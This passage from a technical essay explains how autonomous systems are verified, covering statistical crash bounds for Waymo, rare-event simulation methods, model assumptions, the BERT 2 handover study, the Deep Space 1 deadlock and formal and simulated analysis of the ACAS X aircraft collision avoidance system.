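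Another reason for caution is that an empty car has nobody inside to injure, and *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports that Waymo now drives nearly half of its California miles without a passenger. Waymo answers that its airbags go off whether or not anyone is on board, and crashes with an airbag deployment fell by 82% as well.

A harder problem is that the software keeps changing. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) quotes Bryan Reimer of MIT raising this objection, which resembles Littlewood and Strigini's point about repairs. Most of Waymo's analyses pool all versions. For serious injuries, pooling might be unnecessary. The human benchmark is 0.21 such crashes per million miles, so about 14 million miles without one would show that a new version does better, and the fleet drives that far in less than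 a month. For deaths, no single version is likely to stay in use long enough to show this.

The record also covers only surface streets. On 11 November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways. Sataua reports that three of them had driven into an active construction closure, and that another had tried to get around police cars that were slowing traffic. There were no injuries or collisions, so a count of crashes would have missed the flaw. Corrective changes made after similar incidents in May hadn't solved the problem. The 3/p rule applies only to trials from the conditions that the robot will face, so 271 million miles of city driving can't be used to bound the failure rate at freeway construction sites.

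### Making the rare event common

Testers can set the probabilities of events in a simulation. *Importance sampling* uses this control to make failures more frequent than they really are, then corrects the result so that the estimate still applies to the original probabilities.

Suppose the corridor robot hits someone only if three independent things go wrong on the same trip: a person steps out of a doorway, the sensor misses them, and the floor is wet. Each has a probability of 1%, so a collision has a probability of one in a million. The tester raises each probability to 50%. Now one run in eight ends in a collision. To correct for this, each collision counts not as 1 but as the ratio of its real probability to its simulated one:

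(0.01/0.5)³ = 0.000008.

About 125 of 1,000 runs end in a collision, so the estimate is 125 × 0.000008 / 1,000, or one in a million. Its typical error is about 8%. Ordinary sampling would need 143 million runs for the same precision.

Ding Zhao and colleagues at the University of Michigan applied this method to crashes in which another driver cuts in too closely in front of an automated car, in *Accelerated Evaluation of Automated Vehicles Safety in Lane-Change Scenarios Based on Importance Sampling Techniques* (2017). They built a statistical model of lane changes from recordings of real traffic, then skewed it towards dangerous manoeuvres by repeatedly running simulations and making the lane changes that had caused trouble more likely. They then weighted the results to estimate the rates of conflicts, crashes and injuries in normal traffic. The method was about 2,000 to 20,000 times as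 fast as ordinary sampling, so 1,000 simulated miles exposed the car to as much danger as 2 to 20 million miles on the road. The car under test was also simulated, and the speed-up applies only to this type of crash.

The method can fail badly if the tester overlooks a cause. Suppose a software fault also makes the robot hit someone once in a million trips, whatever the people, sensors and floor are doing. The true probability of a collision is then two in a million. But the tester hasn't raised the odds of the software fault, so 1,000 runs have only a 0.1% chance of containing it. The estimate will almost certainly be near one in a million, half the true value, with a misleadingly small margin of error.

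### Copying the runs that come close

*Importance splitting* keeps the probabilities of random events unchanged. The tester divides the path to a failure into stages, such as passing within two metres of a person, then within one metre, and so on until contact. The simulator copies only the runs that reach the next stage, saving the state at that point and starting several new runs from it, each with fresh random events.

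Say there are six stages, and a run that has reached one stage has a 10% chance of reaching the next. The tester starts 1,000 runs, of which about 100 reach the first stage. From those 100 saved states, the simulator starts 1,000 new runs, and so on. Multiplying the six fractions gives

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = one in a million.

This takes 6,000 partial runs. If the stages behave independently, the typical error is about 23%. Ordinary sampling would need over 18 million full runs to achieve the same error.

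Splitting is easier to apply to complicated software, because the tester doesn't have to know the probability of every random event to calculate weights. The simulator only has to save a state and continue from it. But failures must build up gradually, so that the tester can define stages leading up to them. A near miss can be a stage before a collision, but a sudden program crash may have no detectable stage before it. The stages must also reflect the danger, because if they depend only on distance, the simulator may spend its time copying robots that are passing people harmlessly at walking pace.

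### Searching for the worst case

A tester who wants to find a failure but doesn't need its probability can ignore how likely the test conditions are. *Guided search*, also called falsification, scores each run by how close it came to breaking the requirement. An optimisation program then adjusts the conditions to bring later runs closer to a failure. For **G** ¬collision, the score could be the smallest gap between the robot and an obstacle, where a negative gap means a collision.

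The braking robot's faulty rule, which allowed it to accelerate at 1 m/s with only 35 cm free, makes a good target. The search can vary the free distance and the time until the robot's next decision, which is at most 0.1 seconds. It might proceed like this:

| Free distance | Time to next decision | Gap when the robot stops |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 m | 0.05 s | 67.3 cm |
| 0.50 m | 0.05 s | 17.3 cm |
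| 0.35 m | 0.05 s | 2.3 cm |
| 0.35 m | 0.08 s | −2.5 cm |

Four runs are enough here because every step towards the failure lowers the score, so the search finds a combination that random tests could easily miss. Researchers have used more elaborate versions of this search on systems as complex as aircraft collision avoidance.

The collision in the last row is a genuine counterexample, but the search doesn't estimate how often it would happen. Some versions of the search look for the most probable failure, which helps an engineer decide what to fix first, but the overall risk also depends on all the other possible failures.

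A search that finds no failures is harder to interpret. Its runs aren't random draws, so the 3/p rule doesn't apply, and the optimiser may have got stuck in a region where every small change improves the robot's chances. Testers therefore need another way to judge when they have searched enough. In *Testing, Validation, and Verification of Robotic and Autonomous Systems*, Araujo, Mousavi and Varshosaz reviewed 195 studies of methods for checking robots, from physical tests to model checking, and found that many had no rigorous measure of how effective or thorough the method was.

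Suppose the programmer corrects the braking rule to require 40.75 cm. The search would push the gap down towards zero and then make no further progress. That would be a good reason to suspect that the rule is safe, but more runs couldn't prove it. The invariant proof shows that the rule is safe for the robot in the model.

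## What a result is worth when the model or its odds are wrong

The proof about the corrected braking rule assumes that the robot can slow down at 2 m/s². If someone has just mopped the corridor and the robot manages only 1.5 m/s², the theorem is still true but doesn't apply. There, a robot that starts accelerating from 1 m/s with exactly 40.75 cm free, as the rule permits, can hit the box at 0.55 m/s.

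Probabilities depend on assumptions too, and usually on more of them. In the example of the letter, the door was open with probability 0.8 on each visit, independently, so the robot found it shut three times in a row with probability 0.008. Suppose instead that the occupant is away on 5% of days, when the door stays shut, and that the door is open 84.2% of the time on other days. The door would still be open on about four visits in five, so the modeller's 0.8 would be right, but visits on the same day would no longer be independent. The chance of finding the door shut on all three visits in one day would be about 5.4%, nearly seven times as high.

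### Is a passer-by an opponent or a coin toss?

Someone has to decide how the model represents everything the robot doesn't control. Suppose the robot meets a person in a corridor, and the person may either keep to their own side or step into the robot's path. If they step into its path, the robot's sensor misses them 8% of the time, and the robot hits them when it does. The requirement is that at most 5% of such meetings end in a collision.

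| The person | The sensor | Result | Within the 5% limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| May do either | May miss or not | A collision is possible | No answer |
| Steps out half the time | Misses 8% of the time | 4% | Yes |
| May do either | Misses 8% of the time | Between 0% and 8% | No |

The top row models the surroundings as an opponent, as a strong plan does. A requirement counts as met only if it holds whatever the opponent does. The middle row models everything as chance, as RHINO's projections do. The bottom row combines the two in a Markov decision process, which makes sense if the engineer has tested the sensor but knows nothing about the people.

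Treating a person whose behavior is unknown as an opponent is cautious, but it can be too cautious, because no robot can avoid someone who is determined to be hit. The robot may also have choices to make. Kwiatkowska and colleagues describe *stochastic games* for this case, in which several players make choices and chance determines the rest. The players can be pure opponents, or each can pursue its own goal. The second kind suits a corridor better, because most people also want to avoid a collision.

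### A simulator has to choose

The mixed model is hard to sample because it contains no odds for whether the person steps out. According to slides by Hartmanns and Timmer, *On-the-fly Confluence Detection for SMC*, the standard technique is to give every option the same probability without saying so, which produces "some value". Here the value is 4%, so the tool reports that the robot is within its limit. At a doorway where everybody has to step into the robot's path, the figure is 8%.

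A simulator that makes choices by coin toss is much less likely to find a failure that depends on several choices. Suppose the robot's software freezes only if two processes take turns in one particular order, which involves 20 choices between two options. The simulator would produce this order on average once in 1,048,576 runs. The scheduler on the real robot doesn't toss coins, and it might produce the same order whenever the robot is busy with its camera. Three million simulated runs without a freeze would show only that the software rarely freezes under a coin-tossing scheduler.

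Many choices make no difference, such as which of two unrelated processes goes first. Hartmanns and Timmer list a method that recognises such choices during the simulation and ignores them, which leaves the statistical guarantee intact. For choices that do matter, Henriques, Martins and colleagues (2012), in *Statistical Model Checking for Markov Decision Processes*, search for the worst strategy:

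1. Start with coin tosses and simulate many runs.
2. For each option, work out what fraction of the runs that used it ended in failure.
3. Make the options with the highest fractions more likely, and repeat.
4. Finally, fix the most likely option in each state and apply ordinary statistical model checking.

In 1,000 simulated meetings, about 500 people step out and the robot hits 40 of them, or 8%. It hits none of the people who stay put. If the search gives the old strategy and the new preference equal weight, people step out 75% of the time in the next round and 87.5% in the round after that. Eventually they always step out, and the collision rate in the final test is 8%, which is above the limit.

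A strategy that breaks the limit is a real counterexample, apart from a small risk of error in the final test. If the search finds none, it may have missed one, so Henriques and colleagues repeat the search to gain confidence. But the search needs failures to learn from. In the example with 20 choices, the first 1,000 runs will almost certainly contain no freeze, so no option looks worse than any other. The search also considers only strategies that choose actions based on the current state alone. At the jamming door with two actions left, the best strategy is to push once and then phone, which succeeds with probability 0.925. The state is the same before and after a push that changes nothing, so unless the modeller adds a step counter, the search would miss this strategy and find only one that succeeds with probability 0.900.

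Another option is to draw whole strategies at random and simulate each one. This works well in the corridor, where half of the fixed strategies have the person step out, but badly for the freeze, where only one strategy in a million is fatal. D'Argenio, Legay and colleagues (2014), in *Smart Sampling for Lightweight Verification of Markov Decision Processes*, acknowledge that simple sampling may be inefficient at finding the best strategy and offer "smart" algorithms that do substantially better. Budde, D'Argenio and colleagues (2020), in *An efficient statistical model checker for nondeterminism and rare events*, combine smart sampling with importance splitting in one tool, which still only approximates the worst case.

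### Ranges instead of single numbers

Engineers often know the odds only roughly. In that case the model can give a range for each probability, and the checker assumes that an opponent picks the exact value from that range.

Suppose the figures for the jamming door came from 100 recorded pushes, of which 70 opened the door and 5 jammed it. The Clopper-Pearson method gives 95% intervals of 60.0% to 78.8% for opening and 1.6% to 11.3% for jamming. If a push opens the door with probability o and jams it with probability j, the door eventually opens with probability o/(o + j). The worst case is 0.600/(0.600 + 0.113), or about 0.84, and the best is 0.788/(0.788 + 0.016), or about 0.98. The single figure of 0.933 suggested that the door meets a requirement of 0.9. The range shows that 100 pushes are too few to tell, though they are enough for a requirement of 0.8. (Both intervals are right at least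 90% of the time, so the range is no certainty either.)

Ranges help only when the numbers are slightly off. When the occupant is on holiday, the chance of finding the door open drops to zero, far outside any reasonable range around 0.8. Ranges also can't account for an event that the modeller never thought of.

### Handing over a table leg

Webster, Western and colleagues (2016), in *A Corroborative Approach to Verification and Validation of Human–Robot Teams*, examined one task with a formal model, a simulator and a real robot, and found the reason whenever the results disagreed. In the task, BERT 2, a legless humanoid robot, helps a person assemble a table. It picks up a part, holds it out, and lets go if its sensors detect that the person is looking at the part, pulling on it and touching it. At least 95% of handovers should succeed in a factory, and at least 60% in a research laboratory.

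| Method | Successful handovers |
|---|---|
| Formal model, first version | 99.9995% |
| Simulation, first version | 80 of 100 |
| Trials with ten people | 88 of 100 |
| Simulation after tuning | 439 of 500 (87.8%) |
| Formal model after corrections | 88.0% |

The probabilistic model checker PRISM calculated the result from a formal model about 300 lines long. The simulated person always did the right thing, and each sensor was right 95% of the time, a figure that was a guess. The robot kept reading its sensors until all three conditions were met or 100 seconds had passed, so it almost never failed.

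The simulator ran the robot's real control code with a physics engine, and in simulation the part sometimes fell out of the robot's hand. Nobody had considered this, and the formal model did not allow for it. Before inviting volunteers, the researchers had the real robot grasp and carry the part 100 times, and it dropped the part three times. The problem was therefore real, but the simulator's drop rate of 20% was too high.

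Ten volunteers then practised and did ten handovers each. Twelve of the 100 handovers failed: the robot dropped the part in two, didn't register the person's pull in seven, and lost track of the part's position in three. The untuned simulator had reproduced neither kind of sensor failure. Its 80% was closer to the real result than the formal model's figure, but only because it produced far too many drops, which offset the missing sensor failures.

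To tune the simulator, Webster and colleagues gave the objects more realistic weights and materials, made the tracking system misplace the part in 3.1% of readings, and reduced the weakest pull from 5 newtons to 1 by trial and error. In one of the 500 new runs, the control program crashed because the motion planner didn't respond in time. The trials had never shown this crash, probably because a fault that occurs once in 500 handovers has an 82% chance of not appearing in 100.

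Sensor errors account for about 10 of the 12 percentage points in the formal model's error, and dropped parts for only about 2. When the researchers put the measured sensor error rates into the model, the success rate was still 99.9995%. Those rates counted failures per *handover*, but the model applied them to every *reading*, so a correct reading could always make up for an earlier mistake. Once the model allowed only one reading per handover, the success rate fell to 90.0%. Adding the drops lowered it to 88.2%, and adding the crash to 88.0%.

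The mistake about readings resembles the one about the holiday. The model treated repeated readings as independent. But Webster and colleagues traced the pressure failures to people who pulled too gently, and someone who pulls gently now is likely to still be pulling gently a moment later.

The three methods agreed to within about 0.1 percentage points, and Webster and colleagues say this justifies more confidence than the trials alone could give. But the agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the corrected formal model essentially multiplies success rates, nearly all of them from the same 100 trials: 0.929 × 0.969 × 0.98 × 0.998 = 0.880. The researchers had also tuned the simulator to match those trials. Predicting the results of ten new volunteers would have been a better test. The 88 successes in 100 trials are compatible with a true rate anywhere from 80% to 94%. This range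 excludes the factory's 95%, but it doesn't allow for the fact that seven of the 12 failures involved just two people.

The disagreements were more common and more useful. The robot had to hand over the part whenever the person was ready. The simulated robot did so in all 446 runs that tested this requirement, but the real one failed in 10 of 98 trials. The simulator's check had defined "the person is ready" as "the sensors report that the person is ready", so a sensor error could never count as a failure. The robot also had to start at restricted speed. It broke this rule in 20 of 98 trials and 63 of 500 simulations, but nobody could check the rule in the formal model because the model didn't include speeds.

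### The deadlock on Deep Space 1

Remote Agent was a NASA program that planned and controlled the activities of the spacecraft Deep Space 1 during an experiment in May 1999. One part, the Executive, carried out the plans by running many tasks at once. Model checking found a bug before the flight, and the same kind of bug stopped the program in space.

Havelund, Lowry and colleagues describe both events in *Formal Analysis of the Remote Agent Before and After Flight*. In April and May 1997, they used the model checker Spin to examine some of the Executive's core services, which let a task lock a condition, such as "the camera is on", so that no other task can change it. Reducing about 3,000 lines of LISP code to a 500-line model took 12 person-weeks, and the searches took at most 20 seconds. The researchers found five errors, four of which occurred only when processes interrupted each other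 at particular moments. The program's developers said that testing would probably not have revealed them.

One of the errors was in a process that watches for broken locks. The process checks whether anything has changed and, if not, sleeps until the next change. If a change arrives after the check but before the process falls asleep, the process misses it and stays asleep.

On 17 May 1999 Remote Agent took control of the spacecraft. The next morning it failed to switch off the ion engine on schedule, because two threads of the Executive were each waiting for a signal from the other. An event had arrived after one thread checked for it but before that thread went to sleep. Nayak, Bernard and colleagues (1999) report in *Validating the DS1 Remote Agent Experiment* that the deadlock had not occurred in thousands of runs on the ground.

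The deadlock occurred in another part of the Executive, which programmers wrote after the 1997 check had ended, so the model checker hadn't missed the bug and nobody had ignored its warning. That check was a trial of the technology, and Havelund and colleagues had neither the task nor the resources to cover the whole program.

After the failure, the group tried to find the bug over a weekend without help from the Remote Agent team. Some members picked out about 700 suspicious lines of code, and others modelled them in Java without being told what to look for. By Sunday the model checker had found the deadlock. The exercise was only partly blind, because members of both groups recognised the pattern from 1997, and they knew the failure involved communication between the planner and the Executive.

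The ground tests had sampled thread orders with whatever odds the test computers happened to produce. Those odds depend on the operating system and on what else is running, so thousands of clean runs on the ground put no limit on the chance of a deadlock in space. The model checker needed no odds because it allowed for any thread order the scheduler could produce.

The mission's managers then decided not to send up a repair. They thought it had been tested too little, and experience on the ground suggested that the deadlock was very unlikely to recur in a final six-hour run. The same experience had failed to reveal the problem, but sending the repair would also have been risky, and the team had a fallback procedure ready. The deadlock didn't recur during that run.

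Wrong numbers also affected the tests of Remote Agent's planner. The testers assumed the spacecraft would take at most 20 minutes to turn, but some turns could take over an hour. Partly because of this error, the planner turned out, a few months before the flight, to run out of time on problems the formal tests had never included.

### Which approach suffers more from a wrong model?

Adding detail to a model reduces what it leaves out but introduces more numbers that can be wrong. In the BERT 2 study, the modeller's assumptions about how the robot worked caused more error in the formal result than the guessed numbers did. Replacing the guessed sensor error rates with measured ones changed the result by less than a ten-thousandth of a percentage point, while allowing only one reading changed it by ten percentage points. In the simulator, however, a few unrealistic physical values made the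 robot drop the part almost seven times too often.

How much a wrong number matters also depends on what the result is used for. RHINO assigned a probability of 0.9 to A-113 being open and 0.8 to the letter being yellow, which gave its plan a 72% chance of failure. If the true values were 0.7 and 0.6, the plan would still fail 42% of the time, and a slightly longer route would still be a good way to avoid that. Wrong odds matter more when failures are rare. In the earlier example, a collision required a person, a missed reading and a wet floor, each with a probability of 1%, so its probability was one in a million. If the wet floor causes the missed reading, so that the two always occur together, the probability is one in ten thousand, a hundred times as high. Rough odds are therefore good enough for finding the likely flaws that interested Beetz and Grosskreutz, but not for calculating the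 risk of a serious accident.

A proof about motion usually needs limits rather than odds, and the engineer normally knows which way to err. The engineer can allow for the mopped floor by designing for braking at 1.5 m/s², which raises the required distance from 40.75 cm to about 51 cm, without knowing how often the floor is wet. The robot can also monitor its own braking and react if it falls short. But if the real value is even slightly outside the limit, the guarantee no longer holds. With probabilities, it is often unclear which assumption is the cautious one. A higher chance that A-113 is open makes it more likely that RHINO will end up with two yellow envelopes, but less likely that the letter in A-113 will stay there all day.

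A wrong model does less harm when it produces a warning than when it produces a clean result, because engineers can check a warning against the real system. Havelund and colleagues left most of the Executive out of their model and had no proof that the simplifications were harmless, but they could look for each of the five errors they found in the real code, and all five were there. In Bristol, 100 test grasps were enough to show that the simulated drops were a real problem, though the simulation exaggerated it. The 99.9995% success rate gave engineers no specific fault to check, and it seemed fine until another method contradicted it. Such a comparison needs two separately built models, because Webster and colleagues point out that model checking and testing the same formal model exposes both to the same modelling errors.

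## Aircraft collision avoidance examined by proof, simulation and search

ACAS X, which advises pilots how to avoid mid-air collisions, allows a comparison like the one in Bristol on a much larger scale. Separate teams have examined it using a proof about continuous motion, simulations of millions of encounters, and a search for its most likely failures. The proof and part of the search covered the same prototype, run 13.

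ACAS X is the successor to TCAS, which all large passenger and cargo aircraft must carry. Both systems are designed to prevent *near mid-air collisions* (NMACs), in which two aircraft come within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically. TCAS extends the current flight paths in straight lines and applies a large set of hand-written rules. In 2002, two aircraft collided over Überlingen, Germany, after one pilot followed a controller's instructions to descend instead of a TCAS instruction to climb. TCAS did not reverse its advice to the other aircraft, which was also descending.

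ACAS Xa, the airliner version, has had an agreed standard since September 2018. According to the International Federation of Airworthiness, it became part of the international rules in 2022, and American regulations permit it. AVweb's *FAA Advisory Circular Opens The Door For TCAS Upgrade* reports that it isn't mandatory and should come into use over the next few years. ACAS Xu, the version for unmanned aircraft, can advise turns. Its standard dates from December 2020, and RTCA's *FAA Status Report* (2026) links it to an order on detect-and-avoid equipment that the American regulator, the FAA, signed in February 2026.

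### An advice table computed backwards

A computer works out the advice in advance and stores it in a table. *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos, 2012) describes the model as a Markov decision process with up to 10 million states, recording the aircraft's positions and speeds. The actions are advisories such as "climb at 1,500 feet per minute", or no advisory. The probabilities describe how the aircraft may move and how quickly pilots respond. The model assigns a very large penalty to a near mid-air collision (NMAC) and a small one to an advisory, with extra penalties for strengthening or reversing the advisory.

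As in value iteration, the calculation proceeds one step at a time, working backwards from the moment of a possible collision. For each state, the table records the action with the lowest expected cost. The calculation takes about ten minutes on a desktop computer, although there are more possible trajectories than particles in the universe.

Suppose the system assigns a penalty of 10,000 to a near mid-air collision (NMAC) and 1 to an advisory. If the risk of an NMAC is 1 in 5,000 without an advisory and 1 in 50,000 with one, the expected penalty is 2 without the advisory and 1.2 with it, so the system alerts the pilot. If the risks are 1 in 20,000 and 1 in 200,000, the expected penalties are 0.5 and 1.05, so the system does not alert the pilot, even though an advisory would make the encounter ten times safer. The designers deliberately made some of the advice less safe than it could be,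 because pilots stop trusting a system that interrupts them for no good reason.

The table also depends on the model's assumptions. In a simplified version of the model, pilots always took exactly five seconds to respond, so the table never issued an advisory in the last five seconds before a collision. Some real pilots react faster, so the full model includes a range of delays.

### Regions where the advice is safe

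The finished table is too large for a direct proof. In *Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (2015), Jeannin, Ghorbal, Platzer and colleagues first proved which advisories are safe in which situations, without using the table. They then compared the table with the result.

Take the advisory to climb at 1,500 feet per minute or more. The model assumes that the pilot accelerates upwards at a quarter of *g* or more until the aircraft reaches that rate. Let n(t) be the height gained after t seconds by a pilot who does the bare minimum. A pilot who does more will be higher. If the intruder is r feet away and h feet above, and the horizontal distance closes at r_v feet per second, the advisory is safe if at every future moment

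|r − r_v t| > 500 or n(t) − h > 100.

Heights are relative to the intruder, so they already include its climb or descent. If both aircraft are flying level at the same altitude, n(t) reaches 100 feet after about 5.6 seconds. At a closing speed of 800 feet per second, the advisory is therefore safe if the intruder is more than about 4,940 feet away and the pilot reacts at once.

Using differential dynamic logic, the team proved that no NMAC can occur as long as every advisory meets a condition of this kind. The theorem covers all speeds and distances and every permitted way of following the advisory, and further versions allow for a delayed reaction. It assumes perfect sensors, an aircraft that doesn't turn, and a single intruder flying in a straight line at constant speed.

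Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer later modelled the encounter as a game in *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (2021), with the intruder as a second player that can change its speed or course within limits. They proved that under certain conditions the pilot always has a manoeuvre that prevents a collision. One condition limits how sharply the intruder can manoeuvre, because no manoeuvre is guaranteed to escape a more agile aircraft.

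### Fifteen billion counterexamples

The table stores scores for 648,591,384,375 combinations of distance, speed, direction and previous advisory, and Jeannin and colleagues checked them all. For a three-second reaction time, they found 15,160,434,734 counterexamples (2.3%), where the table's choice failed the safety condition although another advisory would have passed. The remaining 97.7% include some combinations for which no advisory passes, for example because the aircraft are already too close.

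Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016), in *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories*, give an example in which the advice causes the danger. Two aircraft are 4,000 feet apart and approaching head-on at 200 feet per second, so they will meet in 20 seconds. The intruder is 600 feet higher and descending at 25 feet per second, while the other aircraft is climbing at 33 feet per second. Without any advice, they would pass 560 feet apart. ACAS X advises the climbing aircraft "do not climb". If the pilot levels off immediately, the aircraft gains only another 68 feet while the intruder descends to 100 feet above the starting height, so they pass 32 feet apart.

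In a very similar case, the main cause was an inaccurate estimate of the time until the aircraft would meet, and the designers began to improve that part of the system. They had independently found the 20-second example in their own simulations.

Many other counterexamples were less serious, because ACAS X can change its advice every second. The original condition required each advisory to be safe even if the pilot followed it forever. When the team ran some of them through the full system, later advice resolved many. The team therefore proved a second condition, under which an advisory is *safeable* if a stronger or opposite advisory can still prevent the NMAC. Depending on the assumed delays and accelerations, between 32 million and 899 million entries (at most 0.14% of the table) failed this test although a safeable alternative existed.

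In one of these entries, both aircraft are descending. The intruder is 300 feet above and descending at 3,000 feet per minute, while the lower aircraft descends at 2,000. ACAS X advises the lower pilot to maintain the descent. The strongest descent it can order later is 2,500 feet per minute, so the intruder keeps catching up from above. An initial advisory to climb would have allowed a safe outcome.

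The comparison took about eight days on 480 processor cores, but it covered only the stored grid points. In flight, the system interpolates between these points, and the best advisory in the middle of a grid cell can differ from the advisories at all of its corners. The team therefore described its comparison as a thorough test of the table but not a verification.

### Millions of simulated encounters

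Simulation can run the whole system, including the interpolation and the changes of advice. In *Optimizing the Next Generation Collision Avoidance System*, Holland, Kochenderfer and Olson (2013) generated millions of encounters from a statistical model of American air traffic built from nine months of radar recordings. They measured safety by the *risk ratio*, the probability of an NMAC with the system divided by the probability without it.

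*Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) reproduces later figures from FAA studies. The figures give the probability of an NMAC per encounter instead of a risk ratio, but the reductions are still comparable.

| Test | TCAS | ACAS X | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 version, risk ratio | 8.96% | 4.80% | 46% |
| 2013 version, risk ratio | 3.60% | 1.48% | 59% |
| Later version, 6.0 million encounters | 0.0218% | 0.0174% | 20% |
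| Later version, 75.2 million encounters | 0.0436% | 0.0363% | 17% |
| Later version, 100,000 encounters | 4.11% | 1.87% | 54% |

(For the 2012 version, Kochenderfer and colleagues state the reduction as 47% in one place and 54% in another, but their risk ratios imply 46%.)

ACAS X did better in every test, but there is no single figure for how much better. The result for TCAS alone differs by more than a factor of two between the first two rows, so the choice of encounters and assumptions about pilots may matter as much as the choice of system. The later version, simulated on more than 290,000 encounters, improved safety while issuing 52% fewer alerts.

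Holland and colleagues estimated that for every 10,000 near mid-air collisions (NMACs) that would happen without a collision avoidance system, the 2013 version of ACAS X would fail to prevent about 67 and would cause about 81 new ones. More than half of the remaining risk therefore came from the system's own interventions, although TCAS caused twice as many new NMACs.

### Searching for the likeliest failure

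An average of this kind doesn't show how the remaining NMACs happen. Adaptive stress testing is a form of guided failure search that looks for the most *probable* way to reach one. Lee and colleagues, several of whom worked on validating ACAS X, had a learning program choose the pilots' manoeuvres in a simulator. Its reward had three parts:

- a bonus if the run ended in an NMAC;
- a penalty equal to the closest distance between the aircraft if it didn't;
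- at each step, the logarithm of the manoeuvre's probability density under the traffic model.

If two runs both end in a near mid-air collision (NMAC), the one with the more likely manoeuvres scores higher, because adding the logarithms of the densities is equivalent to multiplying the densities.

The FAA supplied ACAS X as a compiled program whose internal state the researchers couldn't read, so their search chose the seeds of the simulator's random number generator. Replaying the same seeds returns the simulator to the same situation, from which the search can try new seeds.

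The search covered 100 two-aircraft encounters, with 2,000 simulations for each, and found NMACs in 18. These often had several causes. In one case, the aircraft crossed in altitude during the five seconds before a pilot responded, so following the order to climb took the lower aircraft back towards the other. In other cases, a pilot briefly flew against the advice or made a sudden, violent manoeuvre. Ordinary random simulation found no NMACs in the same computing time.

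The encounters began in positions likely to lead to an NMAC, and the search then picked the worst plausible manoeuvres, so the 18% is not a failure rate. The densities, such as 5.3 × 10⁻¹⁸ for the altitude-crossing case, can rank failures but are not probabilities.

With three aircraft, 25 of 100 searches found an NMAC. One of these had a density of 5.8 × 10⁻⁷, far higher than the others the researchers describe from these two experiments. ACAS X coordinates aircraft in pairs, and in this encounter each aircraft received conflicting messages from the other two. The system then gave all three the same vertical rate, so they converged without separating in height. The developers already knew of this problem, which also affects TCAS, and were working on it.

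A further experiment searched 2,700 starting situations for encounters in which a later ACAS X prototype failed and TCAS didn't, and found them in ten. It found encounters in which TCAS failed and ACAS X didn't in 22. If the two systems were equally easy to defeat, a split at least this uneven would occur by chance about one time in twenty, so this is only modest evidence that ACAS X is safer. The experiment gives stronger evidence that ACAS X fails because it tends to alert later than TCAS. Alerting later avoids unnecessary alerts but sometimes leaves too little time when an aircraft is climbing or descending fast.

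### Compressing the table into neural networks

The ACAS Xu table takes up more than two gigabytes, too much for older aircraft computers, according to *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2020). Researchers therefore trained 45 small neural networks to reproduce the table's advice in about three megabytes. *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2018) reports that the networks did as well as the table in simulation.

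Most of the early proofs covered only the networks. *Compositional Verification for Autonomous Systems with Deep Learning Components* (2018) describes 177 input regions in which the tool Reluplex proved that a network could not give certain kinds of wrong advice. For 125 of them, the proof excluded every wrong advisory. Another typical requirement is that the network must order a turn if an intruder is straight ahead and approaching. A network that switched between ordering left and right turns every second would always satisfy this requirement, but the aircraft would still fly almost straight at the intruder.

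Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, examined the networks and the aircraft's motion together. They worked backwards from every possible collision, one second at a time, and kept only the earlier states in which the networks would have given the command that led there. If a sequence of these states goes back to a point where the aircraft are more than 60,760 feet apart and the system is not yet active, then the aircraft can collide even with the system on throughout the encounter.

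They rounded positions, speeds and headings to a grid before passing them to the networks, so that the number of cases was finite. When this rounded system failed, they refined the grid until they found collisions that also happened when the original networks received unrounded values. These collisions occurred even with perfect sensors, instant compliance with the networks' instructions and an intruder flying straight. They could prove the rounded system safe with tighter limits on the aircraft's own speed.

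The result applies to an early prototype of the networks, not the 2020 standard. It also doesn't show that compression caused the collisions, because a table designed to balance safety against alerts may itself contain unsafe advice.

Regions proved safe can also expose such faults. *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (2024) used them to check networks that give vertical advice. In level flight, the networks were unsafe after each of six previous advisories to climb or descend, and each case had between 5,259 and 49,428 counterexample regions. Finding the first counterexample took between two minutes and an hour and a half.

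### Were the proof's counterexamples likely enough to matter?

The 2.3% of table entries that failed the safety condition can't be read as a probability either, because the designers placed grid points closer together where the danger is greater, and the table includes situations that hardly any aircraft will ever be in. In one counterexample, an aircraft climbs at 10,000 feet per minute while closing on the intruder at about 1,400 knots. Jeannin and colleagues don't report how often the traffic model would produce the states they found.

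The simulations give a rough upper limit on how often such faulty advice causes an NMAC. The "do not climb" example turns a safe crossing into an NMAC, so a simulation would count it among the NMACs that the system causes. NMACs caused by the system, for any reason, came to 81 for every 10,000 that would happen without a system. If run 13 was similar to the 2013 version, faulty advice of this kind can't have been common under the traffic model. RHINO's detector would almost never have reported it. But NMACs caused by the system made up more than half of the remaining risk, so these faults were still worth finding and correcting.

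Many of the failures that the stress tests found lie outside the proof's model, which has no third aircraft and no turns. But each search explored only one starting situation and could miss failures even there, while the comparison with the safe regions covered every stored entry, however improbable. Only the large simulations measured the total remaining risk.

Those simulations depend on the traffic model. The model behind the table, for example, did not explicitly include approaches to parallel runways. When Kochenderfer and colleagues also tested the system on encounters that the model had not produced, they found that the 2012 version issued 2,783 more advisories than TCAS during such approaches, an increase of 37%. If drones made today's rare encounters frequent, researchers would have to estimate the probabilities again, but the safe regions would remain valid because they don't depend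 on how common any encounter is.

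## Proving a safety supervisor and sampling the rest

Researchers used the safe regions for ACAS X to test finished tables and neural networks. A robot could run such a test while it moves and override every command that fails. Engineers would then have to prove only the override correct, and could evaluate the program that performs the robot's task statistically. If this works, they can have both a safety guarantee and the rich behaviour that Beetz and Grosskreutz wanted to model.

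Proving the safety supervisor also means that fewer trials are enough for the rest of the controller. By the 3/p rule, 50 trials without a failure show only that the failure rate is below about 6%. That bound is too weak to show that a robot won't hit people, but it may be good enough for how often a robot misplaces letters.

### A simple controller in reserve

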